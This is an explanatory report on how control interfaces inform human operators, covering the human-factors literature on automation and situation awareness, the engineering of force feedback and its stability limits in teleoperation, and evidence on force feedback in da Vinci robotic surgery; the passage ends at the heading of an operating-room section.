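# Feedback and transparency for people who oversee AI systems through control interfaces

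## What an operator needs to know to stay in control

Pilots, drivers of partly automated cars, surgeons who work through robotic arms and control-room staff in chemical plants all depend on a control interface, meaning the sticks, wheels, consoles, screens and alarms through which a person commands a machine and learns what it is doing. So do people who supervise software agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating computer programs, accounts and websites. The person in charge is the operator, whose job includes stepping in when something goes wrong. Feedback is whatever the operator receives through the interface, and it always leaves out most of what the machine senses and does. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have investigated for decades how much feedback an operator needs. Much of their evidence comes from aviation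 and the process industries.

### The control loop

An operator has to hold a chemical reactor at 80 °C. The reaction gives off heat, which the operator removes by opening a cooling-water valve. When the gauge falls to 78, the operator closes the valve a little. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) describes the general form in *The "Problem" of Automation*. A system has a desired state, a means of adjusting it toward that state, and a feedback path for comparing its actual state with the desired one, so that a mismatch leads to a further correction. Together these make up the control loop, and a person who does the comparing and correcting is "in the loop".

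If scale builds up in the cooling pipes so that the reactor warms by one degree a minute, an attentive operator with the gauge sees the drift within two or three minutes. An operator with only an alarm that sounds at 90 °C doesn't learn of it for ten minutes, and even then can't tell how fast the temperature is climbing or whether the last turn of the valve helped.

Automating the valve hides the fault in a different way. As the pipes clog, the controller opens the valve further and the temperature stays at 80, so the gauge is accurate but shows no sign of the fault. Someone working the valve by hand would have noticed that the reactor needed more and more water. In the automated plant, everything looks normal until the valve is fully open and no more cooling can be added. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described this as automatic control "camouflaging"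 a failure, because it cancels the changes that would have revealed it. She wanted automatic systems to monitor their own variables for unusual movement and to fail obviously.

### From controlling to supervising

In supervisory control, a computer does what the operator would do in manual control, such as working a valve. The operator watches the computer, agrees or disagrees with its actions, and takes direct control after an error. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, distinguish supervisory control from monitoring, though many people treat them as the same. Someone monitoring a system waits for a critical event, such as a pointer moving past a mark. A supervisor may also choose a plan for dealing with a failure, direct the system to a new goal, or decide from moment to moment whether the person or the computer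 has control.

In both jobs the operator may have to take over and run the process by hand, and most problems occur during this takeover. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, gives the example of someone driving a manual-transmission car in rush-hour traffic, who has direct control the whole time and so never needs to take over. An operator who has lost track because the automation has been doing the work is out of the loop. Kaber and Endsley report that operators in this state tend to miss changes, trust the computer too much, have poor awareness of the system and lose manual skill. They respond more slowly to a failure, and even then may not know which action would help.

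In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982), eighteen subjects either controlled or monitored a system on a two-dimensional tracking display and tried to detect changes in the way it behaved. Those in control were faster and more accurate. Their skill also carried over to monitoring, but skill gained by monitoring did not carry over to controlling, which is a problem for any plant that trains new staff only to watch.

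However, some earlier experiments, including those of Ephrath and Curry in 1977, seemed to favour automatic control. A review of failure-detection research by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, compares these findings with the work of Kessel and Wickens. Both results could be right. A monitor has less work to do, and if the automation does not correct for the fault, the error is easy to see on the display. A person at the controls makes the error less visible by partly correcting for it, but can feel that they are pushing harder or more often than before. Which advantage is greater probably depends on how thoroughly the automation masks the fault.

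### Unfiltered and coded feedback

That feel in the hand is unfiltered feedback, meaning signals from the machine or its surroundings that reach the operator with little selection or processing. Norman takes another example from Shoshana Zuboff's description of a paper mill. Operators there once walked the floor, where they could smell, hear and feel the process. Later they watched meters and displays from an air-conditioned, soundproof glass room above it, and the meters did not give them the same information about the mill's state.

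Coded feedback is a signal that software has reduced to a chosen message. The 90 °C alarm is coded because its sound has only one meaning. Norman complained that each instrument in cockpits and control rooms had its own single threshold and its own buzzer or message, so alarms multiplied and many were unreliable. Bainbridge also thought that large numbers of flashing red lights would confuse operators, but still held that operators need alarms for rare events, perhaps even "alarms on alarms".

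Restoring the raw signal may not be enough to keep operators informed. Norman took part in an informal rerun, in a NASA Boeing 727 simulator, of an incident in which an autopilot had compensated for a fuel leak by turning the control wheel. The wheel moved in full view of the crew, but the second officer missed it, despite having read the report of the original incident. One informal run is slight evidence, but it does show that an operator can miss a visible signal. Coded feedback such as an alarm is hard to ignore, but it can only cover problems that a designer thought of in advance.

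### Situation awareness and how to measure it

Operators need what is usually called situation awareness. The usual account of it, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels. At level 1, perception, the operator notices that the cooling valve is 85 per cent open. At level 2, comprehension, the operator understands that the reactor now needs far more water than usual to stay at the same temperature, so something is wrong with the cooling. At level 3, projection, the operator foresees that the valve will be fully open in about twenty minutes and the temperature will then climb.

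Slides that the US National Academies posted in 2021 use this scheme to describe how automation causes problems. At level 1, people look less at the process as the automation takes on more of it, and they follow its advice without checking the data behind it. At level 2, they don't understand what the automation is doing when it fails, so they intervene wrongly, too late or not at all.

Researchers measure awareness in several ways, none of them clean:

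- **Freeze-and-ask tests.** The experimenter stops the simulation at random moments and asks what is happening and what will happen next. Endsley's version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. It tests real knowledge, but nobody can freeze an aircraft in flight.
- **Live probes.** The questions come while the task continues, as in the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes its use with 22 volunteer test pilots in UH-1H helicopters. The questions add work, and may direct attention to the thing asked about.
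- **Rating scales.** Operators score their own awareness afterwards. Workload usually gets the same treatment, most often with the NASA Task Load Index, which asks about things like mental demand, time pressure and effort. The helicopter researchers used both kinds of scale to check their live probes.
- **Performance.** The experimenter records whether the operator stepped in, how soon, and whether the action was right. This is the outcome everyone cares about, but a slow takeover may come from rusty skills as easily as from poor awareness.

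Self-ratings of awareness deserve the most suspicion because an operator who has missed something does not know it. SA Technologies, Endsley's company, lists among its publications a 2020 meta-analysis of the divergence between objective and subjective awareness. A newer approach estimates awareness from physiological signals. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025), volunteers worked through a NASA set of simulated piloting tasks, which included watching an autopilot and taking the joystick when it failed. They lost money for every second that any part of the task stayed out of bounds. If such estimates hold up outside the laboratory, they would measure awareness without interrupting the operator.

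### Bainbridge: the hardest tasks and the least practice

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is the classic explanation of why things go badly when operators take over from an automated system. The designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated, which leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator gets these tasks whether or not people are good at them, and often nobody has thought about how to support the operator in doing them.

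An operator who takes over from an automated system needs manual skill, among other things. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over. Operators also usually take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

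Operators also need to know how the process behaves, which they learn by acting on it and seeing the results. People remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

The operator also needs a current picture of the process, and building one takes time. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over when an alarm sounds doesn't have that time.

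Automation leaves operators the job of monitoring, which Bainbridge thought close to hopeless. Citing vigilance experiments from around 1950, "Ironies of Automation" says it is "impossible" to keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happens on the source being watched. "Impossible" is too strong, because detection in those experiments got worse over time but did not stop. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The deeper problem is that if the computer has the job because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

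Bainbridge recommended that operators take hands-on control for part of every shift, or practice on a simulator where that isn't feasible, and that systems shut down automatically wherever stopping is cheap and simple. The paper's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge based these arguments on studies of process operators, not on an experiment, and did not estimate how large any of the effects are.

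### Norman: poor feedback, not too much automation

Norman accepted nearly all of this but concluded instead that the harm comes from automation that works without keeping anyone informed, not from automation itself.

Norman argues for feedback with a thought experiment. In one version, a captain hands the aircraft to the autopilot. In the other, the captain hands it to the first officer, who flies by hand. An engine then slowly loses power. The autopilot compensates silently until it reaches its limit. The first officer would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the two of them would start looking for a cause. The captain is equally removed from the controls in both versions, so Norman concludes that the missing remark makes the difference.

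The first officer in this story is somewhat idealised. Norman also cites a simulator study at United Airlines in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem. Norman sees this as support for his thesis, because feedback failed with no automation involved. The study also shows that a person in the autopilot's place may not speak up either.

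According to Norman, designers leave feedback out because the machine works without it. An engineer asked to build a device that holds a temperature has finished once it does so, and the need for feedback appears only when the device meets something it cannot handle.

The paper therefore makes its best-known recommendation, that designers should make automation either less intelligent or more intelligent. The automation of 1989 was in between. It could take over routine work but could not deal with every abnormality or discuss it with the crew. Making it less intelligent means removing some of it, so that the operator stays informed by doing the work. In the reactor, the operator would control the valve again. Making it more intelligent means building a controller that detects when it is compensating more than usual and reports this at a sensible moment, without becoming what Norman called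 a nagging "back-seat driver". Norman thought any competent programmer could do this for one known fault, but that nobody knew how to do it for faults in general.

Norman (2015), in *The Human Side of Automation*, still treated partial automation as the dangerous stage, in this case in cars, and asked designers to think of driver and automation as a team. But a more capable machine does not necessarily give people more information about what it is doing. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argues that Bainbridge's warnings still apply to AI and adds new problems, including that people find it hard to understand AI and see its limits.

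### Testing the out-of-the-loop problem

If Norman is right, better feedback should solve most of the problem, but it will help less if the cause is that people understand a task less well by watching it than by doing it. In a relevant experiment, published in 1995 as *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends choices. They set its role at one of five levels, from lowest to highest: giving no help, offering advice, acting if the person agreed, acting unless the person objected, and deciding alone. Later the expert system failed, and the subjects had to decide for themselves.

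After the failure, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked manually, and had lower situation awareness. Their comprehension suffered more than their perception, in that they had seen the facts but understood less well what they meant. Intermediate levels of automation did less damage. Endsley and Kiris considered lapses of vigilance and changes in feedback as possible causes, but judged the shift from active to passive processing the most likely one. Their conclusion is a problem for the strong form of Norman's thesis, though we can infer little from a slow decision task about a machine whose controls push back against the operator's hand.

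Kaber and Endsley followed with a faster task, in which thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes moving toward the centre of a screen. Ten levels of automation divided monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out between the student and the computer. In some trials the computer handed back full manual control three times, at random, for a minute each time. In others the experimenters froze the screen to ask questions. The students eliminated the most boxes when they did the planning and the computer helped carry out the plan, and they did worse when they shared the planning with the computer.

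*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports that people recovered worse from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the actions. But awareness was higher, and workload lower, when the computer chose among the options. So people who score well on an awareness test may still take over badly after a failure, and an experiment that measures only awareness or only takeover can be misleading.

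The time available to respond also matters. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator can do nothing useful about a failure that unfolds in a few seconds, so the response has to be automatic, whereas a process that can be left alone for several minutes gives the operator time to work out what is happening. Advice to "give the operator more feedback" is therefore too vague to guide a design. In a reactor, for example, designers have to decide whether to give the operator the valve position as well as the temperature, and whether to convey it through a needle, a stiffening lever or a spoken remark. It also has to arrive early enough for the operator to protect the pipes. For any machine, designers need evidence about which signals to provide, in what form, and how soon.

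## How force feedback works, and why it is never perfect

Haptic feedback is information the operator receives through touch, as force, movement or vibration. Force feedback is the kind that pushes back on the hand in proportion to a measured or calculated force. It dates back to nuclear research in the 1940s and 1950s, when Raymond Goertz built manipulators for handling radioactive material from behind a shielded wall. As Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues (2016) recount in *Telerobotics*, the first ones were slow and awkward because operators worked them with on–off switches and felt nothing. Goertz then joined pairs of matching arms with gears, linkages and cables, so that forces and vibrations passed through the metal into the operator's hand. This feedback was about as unfiltered as feedback from a remote machine can be, but the operator had to stay within reach of the linkage. Goertz's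 later electrical versions removed that limit by putting motors at both ends. With such a machine, the operator feels only what the handle and its motor produce.

### From the hand to the contact and back

When an operator moves a handle to press a remote robot's finger against a pipe, sensors measure the handle's position and a computer converts it into a target position for the robot. The robot's motors drive the finger toward the target until it meets the pipe. A sensor measures the contact force, or a computer calculates it. The return link sends this value to the handle, where a motor pushes on the operator's hand. The push moves the handle slightly, which changes the target position, and the cycle repeats.

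One of the two basic ways to produce the returning force is a position–position design. Each machine is driven toward the other's position, as if a spring and a damper (a device that resists motion in proportion to speed) connected the handle to the finger. When the pipe stops the finger, the gap between the two positions grows and the imaginary spring pulls the handle back. This design needs no force sensor and is very stable, but the operator also feels the remote robot's friction and inertia, even when it moves through empty air. If outside forces can't easily move the robot's joints, the contact force may never reach the operator's hand.

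A position–force design puts a force sensor at the robot's tip and sends its reading to the handle, so the operator feels the contact without the robot's own weight and friction. This makes the system less stable, because a small hand movement against a stiff pipe can produce a large force, which throws the handle back and sharply changes the command.

Designers also have to choose how to scale motion and force. If a tool moves 1 mm for every 5 mm of hand movement and the forces come back unchanged, everything the tool touches feels one-fifth as stiff as it is. Multiplying the returned force by five corrects this.

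### Impedance and force fidelity

Engineers compare what the hand feels with what the robot touches by using impedance, which is force divided by velocity:

Z = F / v

Empty air has an impedance close to zero because moving through it takes almost no force. A rigid wall's impedance is nearly infinite because no ordinary force moves it. Thick syrup is somewhere in between. Springs and masses are harder to describe with one number. At a given speed, a spring resists long, slow strokes most, while a mass resists short, quick ones most. Engineers therefore write impedance as a function of frequency.

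In a perfect system, the impedance at the hand would equal the impedance of the environment:

Z_felt = Z_env

Force fidelity is how closely the force the operator feels matches the force at the machine. Engineers usually judge it by how closely a system satisfies this equation. Papers on telerobotics, the remote control of robots, call force fidelity "transparency".

Hannaford (1989), in *A design framework for teleoperators with kinesthetic feedback*, treated everything between the hand and the environment as one box with two ports. A port is a place where energy passes in or out, and the power through it is force times velocity. Two equations then describe the whole system, however complicated its insides:

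F_hand = h₁₁ · v_hand + h₁₂ · F_env

−v_robot = h₂₁ · v_hand + h₂₂ · F_env

Each of the four coefficients has a physical meaning:

- h₁₁ is the drag the operator feels when the robot is touching nothing. Ideally it is 0.
- h₁₂ is the share of the contact force that reaches a hand holding still. Ideally it is 1.
- h₂₁ describes how well the robot copies the hand's speed in free motion. Ideally it is −1, where the minus sign only reflects the choice of direction.
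- h₂₂ is how much the robot gives way when something pushes on it and the hand stays still. Ideally it is 0.

Engineers can measure or simulate these values for a real system and compare them with the ideal, which was Hannaford's reason for choosing this form. Since F_env = Z_env · v_robot, the two equations also combine into one for the impedance at the hand:

Z_felt = h₁₁ − h₁₂h₂₁Z_env / (1 + h₂₂Z_env)

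The four ideal values reduce this to Z_felt = Z_env. With real values, an operator moving through empty air feels an impedance of h₁₁ instead of zero. Against a perfectly rigid wall, Z_felt is only h₁₁ − h₁₂h₂₁/h₂₂, so no object can feel harder than that. *Sensorless Four-Channel Control Architecture Using Inverse Dynamics Modeling for Human-Scale Bilateral Teleoperation* (2026) uses both limits as measures of fidelity, along with position tracking in free motion and force tracking in hard contact.

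*Stability and Transparency in Bilateral Teleoperation* (Lawrence, 1993) describes a general control system with four channels, which carry force and velocity in both directions. The position–position and position–force designs are special cases that use only some of these channels. Niemeyer and colleagues explain that with all four, the robot can start to move as soon as the operator pushes, before the handle has moved. Designers can also use the framework to calculate the impedance the operator will feel and compare different uses of the channels.

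More channels don't remove the conflict between stability and transparency that Lawrence's title refers to. *Robust Immersive Bilateral Teleoperation of Beyond-Human-Scale Systems with Enhanced Transparency* (2025) studies robots much larger than their operators. It finds that perfect fidelity would require two terms, corresponding to h₁₁ and h₂₂, to be zero, which would violate the stability conditions.

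A formula in *Trading Transparency for Stability* (2026), for a system that sends position forward and force back, makes the loss easy to see. Leaving out the scale factors, it is:

Z_felt = Z_handle + Z_robot · Z_env / (Z_robot + Z_env)

The second term is the rule for two springs joined end to end. If the robot's position controller behaves like a spring of 2,000 newtons per metre (N/m) and we ignore the handle, soft tissue of 200 N/m feels like about 180 N/m, which is close, but a metal plate of 50,000 N/m feels like only about 1,900 N/m. The plate is 250 times as stiff as the tissue but feels only about 11 times as stiff.

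Stiffening the robot's controller would help with the plate, but it has drawbacks. Biggers, Jacobsen and Davis, at the University of Utah, analysed position–position control and found a basic trade-off between the stiffness of the connection and the impedance the operator feels in free space. A stiffer connection also tolerates less signal delay.

### Why late forces make a machine shake

A simulated wall is simpler than a remote robot because only the handle is real. The computer reads the handle's position at regular intervals and, if the handle is inside the wall, pushes it out like a spring. Between readings, it holds the force constant.

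The force always corresponds to a slightly earlier position of the hand. While the hand pushes into the wall, that position is shallower, so the force is too weak. On the way out it is deeper, so the force is too strong. The hand therefore gets back more energy than it put in, and the extra energy comes from the motor's power supply. The handle leaves the wall faster than it entered, the operator pushes it in again, and the wall starts to buzz or kick.

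A passive system cannot do this. It never gives out more energy than it had stored at the start plus what it has received since. Springs, masses and dampers are passive. Connecting two passive systems gives another passive system, and a feedback loop made of the two is stable. Engineers rely on this because they can't predict what a robot will touch or how firmly someone will hold the handle. If the equipment between the person and whatever the robot touches is passive, it will be stable with any passive environment, and people generally seem to manage stable contact with passive machines.

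The passivity test is stricter than it needs to be, since a system can fail it and still be stable. It also rules out some useful designs. In the position–force design, for example, the operator can set a heavy robot moving without feeling its weight, so the system must supply the robot's kinetic energy. The operator feels contact more clearly, but the system is not passive.

### A worked example

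Damping removes surplus energy, and a rough calculation shows how much damping the handle needs. If the wall has stiffness K, the time between updates is T and the handle moves at speed v, the force is out of date by T/2 on average, so it is wrong by about KvT/2. When the hand goes in to depth d and out again, the surplus energy is about KvTd. A damper of strength b resists with force bv over the total distance 2d, so it removes 2bvd. The energy removed equals the surplus when b = KT/2.

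The exact condition comes from Colgate and Schenkel (1994), in *Passivity of a class of sampled-data systems Application to haptic interfaces*:

b > KT/2 + |B|

Here b is the physical damping in the handle and B is any damping that the software adds to the simulated wall. Simulated damping increases the need for physical damping because the software calculates velocity from past positions, which makes the damping force late as well.

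In *A New Expression for the Passivity Bound*, Roberts, Moore and Colgate (2024) found and repaired a gap in the original proof, confirming that the condition is both necessary and sufficient for passivity. Their proof applies to a model with one direction of movement that ignores noise and the behaviour of sensors and amplifiers. They write B rather than |B| because they assume it is positive.

For a wall with K = 1,000 N/m and B = 0, the handle needs damping above 1,000 × 0.001 / 2 = 0.5 newton-seconds per metre (N·s/m) with updates every 1 ms, and above 10 N·s/m with updates every 20 ms. An operator moving the handle at 0.2 m/s would feel a drag of 0.1 N with 1 ms updates, about the weight of 10 grams, and would hardly notice it. With 20 ms updates the drag is 2 N, about the weight of an apple, even when the handle is far from the wall.

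A designer could soften the wall instead of adding that drag. If the handle has damping of 1 N·s/m, updates every 1 ms allow the full 1,000 N/m, and a finger pressing with 5 N sinks in 5 mm. At 20 ms the stiffness has to stay below 100 N/m, so the same finger sinks in 5 cm or more, and the wall feels like a cushion. A stiff wall without enough damping may buzz, depending partly on the user's grip. The hand adds some damping, and buzzing is often hardest to prevent when the touch is light.

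Transmission delay is a separate problem from slow updating, because a system can update every millisecond and still act on old data. For a delay of n update intervals, Roberts and colleagues give a safe bound of b > (2n + 1)KT/2 + B, which is exact when B = 0. The table applies this bound to the same wall.

| Update interval | Added delay | Damping needed | Drag at 0.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | none | 0.5 N·s/m | 0.1 N |
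| 20 ms | none | 10 N·s/m | 2 N |
| 1 ms | 20 ms | 20.5 N·s/m | 4.1 N |

The 20 ms delay needs about twice as much damping as the 20 ms update interval because the delayed force is always about 20 ms old, while a force updated every 20 ms is between 0 and 20 ms old, averaging 10 ms.

Two linked robots are harder to stabilise than one handle and a simulated wall. The review *Discrete-time control of bilateral teleoperation systems* (2020) gives a condition for position–position control that becomes b > KT when B = 0. Both robots must meet this condition, and the minimum b is double that for the wall.

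For a long link between two robots, Niemeyer and colleagues give a condition that ignores updating: the added damping at each end must exceed K times the average of the two one-way delays. In 1993, the German ROTEX experiment controlled a robot on the Space Shuttle from the ground with a round-trip delay of 6 to 7 seconds. With K = 1,000 N/m, the added damping would have to be at least 3,000 N·s/m, and moving the handle at 0.2 m/s would then take 600 N, roughly the weight of an adult. ROTEX sent no force back to the operator. ROKVISS, a later German experiment on the International Space Station, used a direct radio link to keep the delay to about 20 ms and provided high-fidelity force feedback.

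### Restoring stability

The simplest remedy is constant damping, but designers have to set it for the longest delay they expect, and the operator feels the drag even when the link is fast.

Wave variables avoid this by changing what the two ends send each other. Each end combines force F and velocity v into two signals:

u = (cv + F) / √(2c)  and  w = (cv − F) / √(2c)

The signal u travels out to the robot and w travels back. The power Fv equals u²/2 − w²/2, so each signal carries its own energy. Delaying a signal delays its energy without adding to it, so the link stays passive however long the delay is.

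The designer chooses the number c. A larger value makes contact forces stronger but also makes the handle feel heavier to move. Ideally, the operator would lower c in open space and raise it just before touching something.

Passivity doesn't guarantee a good feel either. In experiments reported in *Passive Stability and Adaptive Control of Teleoperated System using Wave Variables* (2024), force and velocity kept oscillating over a passive link at longer delays, so the researchers added software that predicts the waves. *Beyond Wave Variables* (2025), which tries to improve on the method with models trained on data, points out that an established four-channel version assumes a constant delay, whereas internet delays vary.

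Another approach tracks the energy flowing through the system and intervenes only when more comes out than went in. *Passivity-based control for haptic teleoperation of a legged manipulator* (2021) describes a test in which an operator moved a handle along a set path with a delay in the link. Without the energy check, the handle and the robot began to oscillate out of step, and as soon as the swings grew, the researchers had to freeze the system to protect the hardware. With the check, both moved smoothly.

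The controller in *Characterization of Real-time Haptic Feedback from Multimodal Neural Network-based Force Estimates* (2021) ran 1,000 times a second. Whenever its recent energy total turned negative, it added damping of up to 250 N·s/m. At 0.2 m/s, the maximum damping produces a force of 50 N, which an operator might well mistake for an obstacle.

### Measured and estimated force

The force that the system returns may be an estimate. A sensor at the robot's tip measures contact directly, but only contact beyond the sensor, so it doesn't detect a pipe pressing on the robot's elbow. Sensors also add cost, and *Design and Experimental Validation of Sensorless 4-Channel Bilateral Teleoperation for Low-Cost Manipulators* (2025) is one of several attempts to do without them.

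The 2026 system for human-scale arms estimates force from a model of the arm's dynamics. The model predicts how much torque, or turning force, each joint would need to make the current movement if the arm were touching nothing. The software compares this with the torque applied and attributes the difference to contact. This can detect a push anywhere on the arm if it turns a joint, but errors in the model also register as contact. If the model underestimates friction in a joint by 1 newton-metre, the operator may feel a force of 2 N at a fingertip half a metre from that joint, even though the fingertip is touching nothing.

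The 2021 system with the energy controller estimated force using neural networks, which were tested on silicone samples. These networks have no explicit friction term for an engineer to check, and their estimates may be wrong for materials unlike those in the training data.

### Touch without a push

Vibration and skin pressure are also haptic feedback. A small motor can buzz against the palm, or a pad can press on the fingertip, without pushing the hand back. Because the signal doesn't move the handle, it doesn't start the loop of late forces, so designers can use touch or sound to present force information without causing instability. The operator can still react badly to a late buzz, but that reaction requires a decision, so it is much slower than the mechanical response to a force.

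When vibration replaces force feedback, the operator loses the physical resistance. A buzz that grows with contact force can warn the operator to stop pressing, but it doesn't stop the hand. Vibration can also accompany force feedback, adding the fast, fine sensations of a tool scraping or tapping that the force motor reproduces poorly. Touch can carry coded feedback too, such as one buzz for a lost grip.

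### An engineered signal

Force feedback can represent things other than physical contact. In *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, Bernard (2025) gave operators of simulated drone groups a handle that pushed back as the group came close to losing its connections. The software calculated this force and added others that centred the handle and kept it within its range. Among 20 participants, the feedback significantly shortened completion times when they steered a single lead drone. When they pulled several drones by a virtual anchor, participants rated the system as more effective with feedback but were not significantly faster.

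A force that carries several meanings can also confuse people. Niemeyer and colleagues warn that if a handle conveys both a vehicle's motion and the obstacles around it, the operator can't tell the two apart by feel and usually needs another source of information, such as a camera.

Even a system built to reproduce contact depends on design choices. *Trading Transparency for Stability* describes a robot that opens the doors of furniture that isn't fixed in place. The software alters the operator's command before the robot carries it out, so the operator feels the response to a pull slightly different from the one they made.

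Force feedback conveys far more than an alarm does because it varies continuously, but it is never completely unfiltered. Engineers choose its scale, its source, its maximum stiffness and the damping that keeps it stable. When a contact feels soft, the operator can't tell by feel alone whether the object is soft or the designers limited the stiffness to allow for a slow link.

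## What surgeons gain from feeling force

In robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and moves a pair of hand controllers, while robotic arms copy the movements with instruments that enter the body through small cuts. The best-known of these robots is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive. It became widely used even though it gave surgeons no force feedback for about two decades. Intuitive's 2026 press release *New meta-analysis shows statistically significant improvements in patient outcomes* reports that more than 21 million patients have had da Vinci surgery, with 3.1 million operations in 2025. Some surgeons have had force feedback on the da Vinci since 2024, so we can now ask whether they do better with it and whether they needed it.

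### Operating by sight

The robot's main competitor was laparoscopy, in which the surgeon works long, rigid instruments through small cuts while watching a screen. Those instruments already dull the sense of touch, so a surgeon switching to the robot from laparoscopy lost less touch than one switching from open surgery. In return, according to *Force in robotic thoracic surgery* (Kneuertz, Mostellar and colleagues, 2025), the robot offered jointed instruments, a magnified 3D view, tremor filtering and a more comfortable posture. By 2010 most prostate removals in the United States were robotic.

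Adding force feedback was also hard. Abayazid (2026), in *A Systematic Review on Haptic Feedback in Medical Robotics*, explains that a force sensor has to fit inside a tool a few millimetres wide and survive steam sterilisation at about 134 °C. Even with such a sensor, the need to keep the system stable limits how accurately it can reproduce forces.

Surgeons learned to judge force by eye, from how far the tissue stretched or deformed, a skill they call "visual haptics". It works less well when the pull is steady, because nothing on the screen changes, or when an instrument is out of view. *Challenges of Robot‐Assisted Surgery in Reconstructive Microsurgery*, a scoping review of operations on very small vessels, cites one surgeon who thought colleagues could quickly pick up a "see-feel" technique, but also a team that blamed damage to a vessel's inner lining on the missing sense of touch.

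### How the da Vinci 5 returns force

The da Vinci 5, launched in the United States in March 2024, works with optional instruments that have strain gauges in their tips. The gauges measure pushes and pulls in three directions about 1,000 times a second, and motors in the hand controllers push back on the surgeon's hands. The gauges don't measure grip, so a surgeon who pinches a piece of bowel too hard feels nothing unusual.

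The surgeon can set the feedback to Off, Low, Medium or High, which changes how strongly the controllers push back. Users typically can't feel forces below about 0.5 newtons (N) at the instrument's tip. The sensors keep recording even at Off, so researchers can use the same instrument to compare surgery with and without feedback. In September 2025, Intuitive added a dial to the surgeon's screen that shows the force at the tip, from 0 to 6.5 N (Intuitive, 2025).

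Other surgical robots also give force feedback. Abayazid describes clinical use of the Senhance and the Japanese Saroa. But most of the recent data come from the da Vinci 5, and Intuitive funded or took part in much of the research.

### Results from 56 laboratory papers

Abayazid's review cites a meta-analysis by Bergholz, Ferle and Weber (2023), *The benefits of haptic feedback in robot assisted surgery and their moderators*, which pooled the results of 56 papers that compared robotic surgery tasks with and without haptic feedback. The papers had 768 participants in total, an average of about 14 per paper.

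They report each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. At a g of 0.83, the average person with feedback does better than about 80 per cent of people without it. In the table, positive numbers mean feedback helped, and "n.s." means the effect was not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Everyone | No surgical training | Novice surgeons | Experts |
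|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less force | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.15 (n.s.) |
| Less time | 0.83 | 1.21 | −0.24 (n.s.) | 0.38 (n.s.) |
| Better accuracy | 1.50 | 1.87 | 1.20 | 2.78 |

The overall figures are large, but the time saving comes mainly from people with no surgical training. Experts showed no clear gain in force or time, though a modest benefit in force is still possible, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.47. Experts did show a large gain in accuracy, but that result comes from only two groups.

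The benefit of feedback also depended on the task. It was largest for guiding a catheter through blood vessels, where g was 1.72 for force and 2.07 for time. Neither effect was significant for cutting tissue. With feedback, people used less force when suturing but were not significantly faster. Results varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any particular operation.

Bergholz and colleagues calculate that it would take 9,627 missing studies with no effect to make their result non-significant. This suggests the effect is real, but small published studies could still exaggerate its size.

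Feedback that pushed back on the hand reduced force more (g = 0.96) than feedback to the skin of the fingertips (g = 0.36). This suggests that part of the benefit comes from the resistance itself rather than from what the surgeon learns about the tissue, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies.

### The da Vinci 5 in the laboratory

The best-controlled study of the da Vinci 5 is a randomised one, *Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery* (Servais, Rashidi and colleagues, 2024). Its participants were 29 surgeons who had each done fewer than 50 robotic operations in the previous five years. They all used the same instruments for seven suturing exercises, which they repeated four times. The first round was a baseline with force feedback off. After that, 15 surgeons had it set to Medium and 14 continued without it.

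Participants with force feedback applied an average of 1.96 N, compared with 2.53 N for those without it, and made half as many errors (0.44 per exercise compared with 0.88). Fewer of their sutures broke or frayed. They were not significantly faster overall, but they finished sooner on the two exercises with real pig tissue, taking 659 seconds instead of 781 on the bladder and 460 instead of 570 on the aorta. The two groups did not differ in the workload they reported.

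The force result is weaker than it looks because the feedback group already used less force in the baseline round, when nobody had feedback. The gap was 0.45 N then (2.28 N against 2.73 N), compared with 0.57 N in the final result. The errors are better evidence because the groups did not differ significantly on them at baseline, but no second observer checked the error counts. The researchers, some of them Intuitive employees, also used one-sided significance tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction.

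Intuitive's best-known figure comes from another laboratory study. When it announced the da Vinci 5's US clearance, Intuitive said that surgeons had exerted "up to 43 percent less force on tissue". According to a footnote on its product page, that figure is for one task, retraction (holding tissue out of the way). The 28 surgeons in the study exerted an average of 3.25 N in that task with the feedback Off and 1.86 N with it on High; the default setting is Medium. The High setting reduced force by 28 per cent in dissection and 32 per cent in suturing.

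Surgeons who had performed more than 200 robotic operations also used less force in this study, which is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis. The High setting may resist the hand strongly enough to affect even experts. Practice could also have contributed, since the published methods don't describe a random order of settings. Intuitive paid for the study and compensated the surgeons.

### The da Vinci 5 in the operating room

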